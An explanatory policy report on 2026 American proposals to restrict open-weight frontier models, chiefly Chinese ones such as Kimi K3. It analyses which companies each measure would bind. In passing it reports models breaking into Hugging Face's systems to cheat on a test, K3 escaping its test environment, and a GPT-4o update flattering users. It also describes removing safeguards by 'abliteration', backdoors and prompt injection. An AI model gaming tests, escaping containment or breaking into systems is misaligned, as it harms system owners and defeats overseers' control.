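# Restrictions on open-weight frontier AI models and whether they should fall on compliant American companies

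## Open weights and the parties a rule can reach

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access through its own or a partner's servers. In July 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether the United States should restrict open-weight models at the frontier, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The effect of such a rule would depend on whom it binds, and many parties handle a model between training and use.

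### What a person gets with a download

Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful outputs. The weights are then stored in files. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order and turns the result back into text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder because the machine has to hold the weights in fast memory. Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible hardware. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal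 device and that most of the capable ones are Chinese.

A customer's software sends questions to a closed model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The developer sees the traffic and can filter it, change the model overnight or cut the customer off. A company that has downloaded a model's weights is not subject to this monitoring or control. It can run the model on its own machines without an internet connection, which matters to a hospital that must keep records on its premises. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the company chooses), study its internals, keep one version indefinitely and give copies to others.

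Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards meant to stop a model helping with serious harm. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who watch for abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with the weights can run the model without the outside safeguards and can weaken the trained refusals by fine-tuning, though the effort required varies. Customers can also override the safety training of some closed models, because their developers sell fine-tuning through APIs, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety group Concordia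 AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a programmer can read how it works and rebuild it, which a file of weights doesn't allow. *The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, the Open Source Initiative, therefore also requires developers to supply the training code and information about the data. Most frontier developers who publish weights withhold both. Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, that most users get the savings and the freedom to customise without needing to reproduce the model. The distinction matters little for a rule about dangerous use, because the weights and the code that runs them are enough to use all of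 the model's capabilities.

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. When Moonshot released K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A host can log, filter and refuse requests, much as the provider of a closed model can. But a customer refused by one host can try the other six or download the weights.

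### The hands a model passes through

Publishing a model's weights divides powers that a closed developer would hold alone. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, argues from this that regulation should hold each party responsible for the decisions it controls. K3 is a convenient example for tracing which party controls which decisions.

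Before publication, the developer, Moonshot, controls nearly everything, including the training data, the trained refusals, the tests, and whether anyone outside the company ever gets the weights. It can also open access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access through an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

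After a developer publishes a model's weights, the licence is almost its only means of controlling how they are used. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American cloud company will probably comply because Moonshot could sue it, but a criminal will ignore the licence. Tse and colleagues report that modified copies that users upload again do not reliably carry the original restrictions on use, so the terms tend to get lost even among people who mean no harm.

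The next party is the download site. The main one, Hugging Face, decides which files to store, what to tell visitors about a model's origin and whether to ask them to accept conditions before downloading. It has no control over training or over copies that people have already saved. American law can easily reach it. Fortune's *It’s official* (2026) describes it as a New York startup, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy for $12.9 billion. But there are other download sites, and Moonshot's page for K3 also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

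A cloud host has more continuing control than the download site because the model runs on the host's machines every time a customer uses it. NVIDIA offers K3 this way, under its own terms of service and with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. A host can check customers' identities and watch for abuse, much as the developer of a closed model does, and it can stop serving the model.

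Businesses that build products on the model decide what data and tools the finished system can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the system permission to run it. Some businesses also retrain the model, and at some point that makes them developers. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider" once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

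An individual user controls only what to ask and what to do with the answer, unless they run the model at home, in which case they also control everything the host and the business otherwise would.

A foreign attacker is a user of this last kind whom American courts can rarely reach. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's own team. Most importantly, they explain how the levels combine, since one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no such skill to download. They also argue that the largest models need so much computing power that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That seems right for people who must run K3 themselves, but it is less reassuring where a careless host will run a stripped version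 for them. A rule on American companies can reach an attacker who rents a server or buys access from one of them, but not an attacker who has a saved copy and a server abroad.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can withdraw a version after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to install it.

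Governments can also use a developer's power to cut off access to a closed model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A letter to Moonshot could not disable K3 for everyone, because its weights are open and users can run their own copies.

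Removing a model quickly does little to stop it from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded it by then and put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, said in a report that year that even if a distribution platform removes a model's weights, people who already have them can share them by other means.

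*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter supporting open weights that Microsoft published and more than 230 companies and organisations signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories dispute what follows from that. The decision to publish is especially important because a developer can delay a release but cannot undo one. If a download site or cloud host later removes a model, it can become harder to find and more expensive to run. That may limit casual misuse, but it does not recall copies already downloaded.

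### Distillation and marginal risk

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop others from copying some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model acquires some of the older one's skill. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a closed model by querying it through the API and training on the answers, and can then publish the new model's weights. The industry letter defends distillation as a long-standing technique and treats unlawful extraction from closed models as a separate wrong that narrower laws should address.

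The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, so it is lower when similar abilities are available elsewhere. The same comparison applies to closed models. Anthropic in effect put the added risk of Fable 5 near zero when it objected to the June directive. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the software flaws that were found by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

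Open weights complicate the measurement in two ways. Testers have to compare what people already have with what a capable team could get out of the model after removing its safeguards, which may be a good deal more than it does as released. Each release also raises that baseline, so a series of models can each add only a little while the total grows large, a problem that Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

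### Three meanings of a compliant American company

Critics often say that restrictions would punish companies that follow the rules. Three kinds of company fit that description, and a rule can burden one kind without affecting the others.

The party a rule can reach is most often a lawful user, a business that would obey a rule against running a model. Frank recounts that Lindy, an American AI assistant, announced it was moving from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, to save money. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face, also a lawful user, used a Chinese open model to investigate after American models broke into its systems in 2026.

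A compliant developer is a company that submits its models to required or requested tests and applies the agreed safeguards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers trained versions of it for biological and cyber misuse to see how much more capable those versions were than other open and closed models. Anthropic says that it, outside testers and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But Fable 5 is closed, so a rule about publishing weights would not affect it.

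Finally, a host may take a model down when told to. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", where "abliterated" means that the part of the model that produces refusals had been cut out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator was still available in November, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker mentions no government order, but a host with a legal duty to remove models would also comply by deleting the file.

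If Congress banned American companies from running Chinese models, Lindy would have to switch again and pay more, while OpenAI could keep publishing weights. A law that made American developers wait for approval before publishing would delay OpenAI's next open-weight model but would not affect Lindy's use of DeepSeek. If a law required named models to be deleted, Hugging Face would have to remove them, but a business that had already saved a copy could keep using it unless the law also banned its use. A large company can have several of these roles at once. Nvidia develops the open-weight Nemotron models, hosts K3 and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

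A use restriction forbids or limits running an existing model, whose weights may already be on servers in many countries. A release restriction forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights that the developer can still withhold. One can be justified when the other is not, so whether the United States should restrict American companies that use open-weight models is a separate question from whether it should restrict American developers that release them.

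## The restrictions proposed in 2026 and whom each would bind

Before the dispute of July 2026, federal policy mostly let developers decide whether to publish weights. NTIA's 2024 report recommended that the government hold off on restricting open weights, keep gathering evidence about their risks and act if the evidence changed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited exports of the weights of very large models but exempted any that the public could download, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration went further and promoted open models. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* called the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan favored American open models partly because many businesses hold data they cannot send to a closed vendor, and partly because open models might become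 the world standard in some fields. It also told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The restrictions proposed in 2026 were mostly about what American companies should do with weights that Chinese developers publish. Encouraging American developers to publish weights does not settle that question.

### The drafts of 2025

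The White House publicly promoted American open models while officials privately weighed measures against Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) describes four of these measures, citing unnamed people close to the administration.

The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with specified goods, software or technology without a licence. In the summer of 2025 the department also circulated draft rules within the administration to use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. The White House considered an executive order that would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. The National Security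 Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered issuing an advisory on Chinese laboratories, which would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, including the Commerce draft. Axios' source gave the draft's target and legal basis but not its terms, so it is unclear whether the draft would have bound only companies hosting Chinese models or every business running one. By July 2026 some opponents of such measures, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left.

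Meanwhile, officials had found a different complaint against the Chinese developers, about how they trained their models. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that the administration was promising a crackdown. The same month, two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models.

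### Kimi K3 and the distillation allegation

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately sold access through its website and API. It released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised. During the eleven days in between, people in Washington argued about the model while nobody outside the company could download its weights.

K3 came second on one independent index of model ability and third on another, though Moonshot said it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), put the lead of American closed models at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine months people had previously debated. thezvi, who was less impressed, guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. He also noted that Moonshot had not submitted K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review of new models.

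People on both sides of the argument about regulation took K3 as evidence. In June, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier releases that failed independent safety tests. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, replied with a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets to mean that K3 was what happened while America built an approval process that Chinese developers would never go through. Two days later he accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

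The administration made its accusation on 22 July, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built a platform to distil American models on a large scale while avoiding detection, and had used it to copy Anthropic's Fable. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that he also alleged the company had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that if distillation by Chinese firms amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Both men defended open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes two official categories of distillation. The administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation that produces cheaper models, but treated industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft.

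Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert, an AI researcher who has visited the company, as saying that "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", because K3 came too soon after it. His argument has some merit, since K3's training data reportedly ended in early 2026 and a developer cannot learn from a model before it can query it. But developers also distill late in training, when they tune a model's behaviour rather than teach it language and facts, and thezvi thinks K3 shows signs of distillation at that stage, probably from Fable.

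In September the government repeated the claim more formally, in an advisory. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. It also lists several older Claude models among Moonshot's sources, and Lambert's point about timing does not apply to those models. Anthropic had said earlier that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

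So Moonshot probably distilled American models to some extent, but the government's case that this explains K3's ability is weaker. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Lambert thinks it contributed relatively little to K3. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and has no commercial reason to flatter a rival, wrote that distillation could not explain away the model's performance, and even thezvi calls it "nothing close to the whole story". A penalty for misconduct requires only that Moonshot distilled the models, but the broader hope that Chinese open models would fall far behind without distillation depends on whether it explains their ability.

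On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

### Two letters from industry

American companies that build on open models had begun to organise before the accusation. On 22 July, the same day as Kratsios's post, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies sent the administration a letter about access to foreign models. Their central complaint, quoted in an Atlantic Council article, was that denying American startups models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence" while foreign competitors could still choose from the global market. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom said that open-weight models powered their products. The signatories also seem to have accepted some regulation, since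 Just Security quotes a request for continued access to open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards", and that wording does not appear in the better-known letter of two days later.

Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed the second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. Chow (2026) reported the letter in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, amid growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models. The signatories asked for narrower laws on unlawful extraction from closed models, computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

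More companies signed later, including Google and OpenAI, which had abstained at first but joined over the following weekend. Just Security conflates the two letters, as though OpenAI and Google had signed the one from 179 companies. The letters make different requests. The Y Combinator letter defends the use of existing foreign models, including Chinese ones. The letter of 24 July never mentions China, Moonshot or K3. Its request to avoid premature restrictions is broad enough to cover a ban on Chinese models, but a government could meet every other request in it and still forbid American companies to run K3.

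Anthropic signed neither version of the second letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open weights and that a ban would not address his most serious security concerns. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists what he wanted instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Only the testing requirement would govern whether a developer may publish weights, and it would apply to American and Chinese developers alike.

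### From the threat of sanctions to December 2026

The administration did not impose the threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on weeks of debate among White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials and industry figures told the newspaper that the options had included sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

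In early August the White House settled a voluntary framework for reviewing new closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The framework would not have restricted K3 anyway, because it relies on developers wanting the American government's goodwill.

The September advisory repeated the accusation but made no recommendations to companies that use Chinese models. The three recommendations in its summary are that American AI developers watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another. Anthropic took similar steps in October. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its new defences had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. *Washington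 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports these measures and notes that Sacks's public comments suggested such defences might reduce the need for the government to step in. By 15 October, when Zhou wrote, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to five more countries, including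 Thailand, through which Kratsios said Moonshot had reached its servers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule and the American laboratories' defences against distillation as joint constraints on how Chinese developers build models. Neither the rule nor those defences stop an American business from running an existing Chinese model.

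Bans on use are in force only in government purchasing. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that the Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies have blocked the company's models internally. Cotton (2026) asked for the prohibition to cover more Chinese models and for a government-wide ban on contractors using them. He gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Moonshot's Kimi. He said large defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon.

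Members of Congress have since drafted versions of this, but none had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would have the Pentagon prohibit models from a list of companies that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, and models substantially derived from theirs.

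The House investigation ended in a joint report on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that delay is expensive, and that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison supports finding out early where Chinese models are running, and one group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". It is weaker support for a ban, because a company can replace a model's weights without physically removing equipment, though the committees say replacement can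 still take months of work.

At the start of December 2026, an ordinary American business could still download K3, run it and sell products built on it as long as it followed Moonshot's licence, but a defence contractor could not use DeepSeek.

### Warnings in place of a rule

The government can also discourage the use of a model without forbidding it. The best-known description of how this might work comes from Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted the Action Plan and now leads strategic futures at OpenAI. He gave it in a post about K3 on X on 17 July 2026, the day after the model's announcement, and onusoz (2026) reproduces the post in full.

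Ball guessed that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone who used Chinese open models. It could do this without a ban by directing every agency to issue soft law, meaning guidance and bulletins without legal force, that spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. He imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin reporting that Chinese models might contain backdoors, and said the warning "needn't be that well justified". A bank would probably drop the model without waiting for proof, because its supervisors can question its choice of software. Ball thought officials should stop short of frightening the largest cloud companies, because that would push startups to "sketchier providers". He assumed the administration would "do some version of this".

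Readers disagree about whether Ball was predicting such guidance or recommending it. CEPA, a think tank, writes that he "has advocated" it, whereas Stout takes the passage as a prediction. The wording supports Stout's reading, since Ball writes that he guesses and assumes, and never says that he wants the policy. But he also calls it the administration's best strategy and explains how to adjust its strength, so it is understandable that some readers took it as advice.

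Ball's forecast has been fairly accurate in substance, though the agencies have been less systematic than he expected. Three days after his post, someone familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that what was happening was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies. According to Just Security, officials floated measures including warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and appearances before hostile congressional committees. The House investigators sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. None of those companies had broken a rule by using a Chinese model, but a general counsel at another company who read about the requests might well advise against using one.

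Informal pressure is hard to challenge for the same reason it appeals to officials. A company can challenge a rule in court, and the agency that wrote it must usually give reasons, but a bank that drops a model after reading a bulletin has no order to appeal. The effect also depends more on how closely a company is regulated than on how dangerous its use of the model is. A bank that sorts customer emails with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, would feel strong pressure, while a three-person startup running the same model on a rented server might never hear of the bulletin.

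### What the proposals forbid

People in the debate often used the word "ban" for very different prohibitions, which fall at different points in a model's life.

Of the possible restrictions, a ban on publishing weights would take effect at the earliest point. No measure that officials were reported to be considering in July would have stopped American developers from publishing weights, and the administration said repeatedly that it wanted them to publish more. The closest proposals are for safety tests, such as Anthropic's in June and Amodei's later call to test both open and closed models. American regulators cannot directly control what Chinese developers release, but Beijing can. The House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction might keep Moonshot's next weights from ever reaching American users or foreign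 attackers, which no American rule in this debate could do.

Restrictions on hosting apply once the weights are public. They include the 2025 draft order on guarantees and liability and the proposed ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers. The draft order would technically have allowed hosting, but few companies can guarantee the security of a model someone else trained, so many hosts would probably have stopped offering Chinese models rather than accept the liability. Under either measure, a business with its own servers could still run its own copy.

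A ban on use would apply even to models running on those private servers. Officials discussed declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, and the Atlantic Council article mentions an earlier proposal by Senator Josh Hawley that could have had a similar effect. Such a rule would be the broadest of the proposed restrictions and the hardest to enforce, because a company can run a model on its own machine without sending traffic to anyone else. One question in the same article is how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a modified version running in Europe.

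Restrictions on selling to the government can affect companies far down a supply chain, even though they look the narrowest. Zhou points out that under the FIREWALL Act an American company with a business application built on a Chinese model could lose its federal customers. The Senate provision extends to models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines). To comply, a contractor would have to know whether any model in the software it buys derives from a Chinese one, and the House committees found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Some suppliers would presumably avoid Chinese models in all their products rather than keep a separate version for the government.

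### What sets each rule off

A rule could apply to any model whose weights anyone can download, which would cover Nvidia's and OpenAI's open models as well as Moonshot's. Sacks accuses the closed laboratories of wanting such a rule, and a source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies bring officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants this. Officials publicly rejected the idea in 2026.

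Most of the proposals would have restricted models by country of origin. Such rules are simple to state, because a list of companies is enough, but they take no account of what a model can do. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes reported that K3 was much less capable at cyberattacks than other frontier models. A rule against Chinese models would still have covered K3, along with small Qwen models that run on a laptop, but not an equally capable model from France.

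A capability-based rule would instead apply to any developer's model once tests or estimates showed it could do certain dangerous things. Just Security argues that every frontier model should be tested for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control, and that only those that pass should be allowed on the American market. This proposal would also bar American open-weight models that failed.

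Bessent's threatened penalty is for covert distillation through fraudulent accounts, so it could in principle apply to an American developer and would spare a Chinese one that trained its models honestly. In practice, this may differ little from a rule based on origin, because all six companies accused in the September advisory are Chinese, and five of them are also among the ten that Zhou lists from the Senate's defence bill. The penalty would also fall partly on people who had done nothing wrong. An American startup that downloaded K3 took no part in Moonshot's training, but it would still suffer if sanctions led its host to drop the model.

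### Who has to obey

American law mostly acts on a Chinese developer through the Americans who deal with it, most clearly when the developer is placed on the Entity List. Axios says a designation would effectively cut off Americans' access unless they had a licence. Stout disagrees, arguing that the list restricts what Americans may supply to the company but does not prevent anyone from downloading what it has published.

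Experience so far supports Stout. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and has kept publishing weights that Americans use. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the break-in. A designation may still make the next model harder to build by cutting the developer off from chips and other American supplies, and it may deter cautious customers.

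Financial sanctions could have a greater effect because of K3's licence. Large companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and an American company could hardly sign one with a sanctioned firm. The big American hosts would then have to drop the model or break its licence. A small company running K3 for its own purposes needs no agreement, so it might be able to keep using the model, depending on how lawyers classify a free download. Banning cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers would have much the same effect.

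The table sorts the main measures by the parties they affect. A measure binds a party directly if that party would break the law by ignoring it. It burdens a party indirectly if the party loses money, supplies or choice because somebody else has to obey the measure, or because the party fears what officials may do next.

| Measure and trigger | Binds directly | Burdens indirectly | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
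| Entity List designation of a Chinese developer (conduct or security) | Companies supplying it with controlled goods, software or technology | The developer; cautious users of its models | Anyone downloading weights it has published |
| Financial sanctions on a Chinese developer (conduct) | American hosts and businesses that pay it or need its agreement | Those hosts' customers; the developer | Attackers abroad with a saved copy |
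| Ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers (origin) | American cloud hosts | Customers who rent the models; the developers | Businesses running their own copies; foreign hosts and their users |
| Hosting only with a security guarantee and liability (origin) | American hosts | Their customers, through higher prices or fewer models | Businesses running their own copies; foreign hosts and their users |
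| General ban on using Chinese models (origin) | American hosts and lawful users | Customers of products built on the models | Attackers abroad; in practice, Americans who hide their use |
| Procurement ban covering contractors and derived models (origin) | Federal agencies and their contractors | American software companies that build on Chinese models and sell to either | Businesses with no government work; attackers |
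| Agency warnings and congressional inquiries (origin) | Nobody, apart from duties to answer the inquiries | Banks and other regulated businesses; prominent users; hosts | Small companies with no close regulator; attackers |
| Safety tests as a condition of entering the American market (capability) | American developers of open and closed models; American hosts | Users who wait for a model or lose it | Chinese developers who publish abroad; copies already saved |
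| The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (location of the customer's headquarters) | Chip exporters; data centres serving Chinese companies | Chinese developers training new models | Everyone using models that already exist |

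## The argument that bans on use burden lawful companies and miss attackers

A ban on using Chinese open-weight models would miss any attacker abroad who had saved a copy. Critics have built their main argument against such bans on that gap. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm worth preventing comes from people who misuse models on purpose.
2. Those people will not obey a ban.
3. They can still get and run weights that a developer has already published.
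4. Lawful users will obey the ban and lose the benefit of the models.
5. The ban therefore costs a lot and prevents little.

Dario Amodei made this argument briefly in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He accepts that open weights may be riskier than closed ones, but he thinks banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His larger worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression. He thinks a ban would not prevent this either, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whatever models American businesses used.

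Many of the people who reach the same conclusion disagree with Amodei about much else. The industry letter published by Microsoft argues that open models help defenders and make safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might work quickly and a defence takes years. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks and Krishnan expect a ban to hand those two companies the market. Amodei's agreement carries some weight because a ban would, as he says, remove competitors to his own products. That weight is limited, since he was answering people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban.

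### Harm without a malicious user

Premise 1 leaves out unintended harm. OpenAI, a legitimate American business, was testing its models in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Uren recounts that they did it to cheat on the test. Those models were closed, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in, but open models can misbehave in the same way. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that K3 has also escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

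A model can also do harm by writing bad code for an honest programmer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by the security company CrowdStrike. The model was up to 50 percent more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The article also reports that Chinese models are unusually susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The victim of that attack is the person running the model, who would be safer if they obeyed a ban.

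Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. A developer could in principle train a model with a backdoor, so that it acts normally until it meets a particular trigger. The Just Security article lists backdoors among the things testers should measure but doesn't report one in a Chinese model. It does report that a Chinese model running on American machines still repeats party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre.

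Some of the danger comes from a model's files rather than the model itself, because loading certain kinds of model file can run hidden code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compared model-sharing sites and found that Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, while OpenCSG, a smaller site, documents no scanning. This risk depends on who packaged the file, so it applies equally to an American model that a stranger has repackaged.

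Interconnects and the much more hawkish article in Just Security agree that using a Chinese developer's API risks sending data to China, while running the weights on one's own machines does not. An official worried about data could therefore forbid American companies to use Chinese APIs but still let them download the weights.

Companies also risk becoming dependent over time, because Moonshot can decline to publish the next version of a model they rely on. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's telecoms companies gained power by becoming suppliers their customers had to return to, and that its AI companies could do the same. She writes mostly about foreign governments, and she thinks their dependence is still shallow because a ministry can move to an American model within months. An American startup that has built its product on Kimi is in much the same position.

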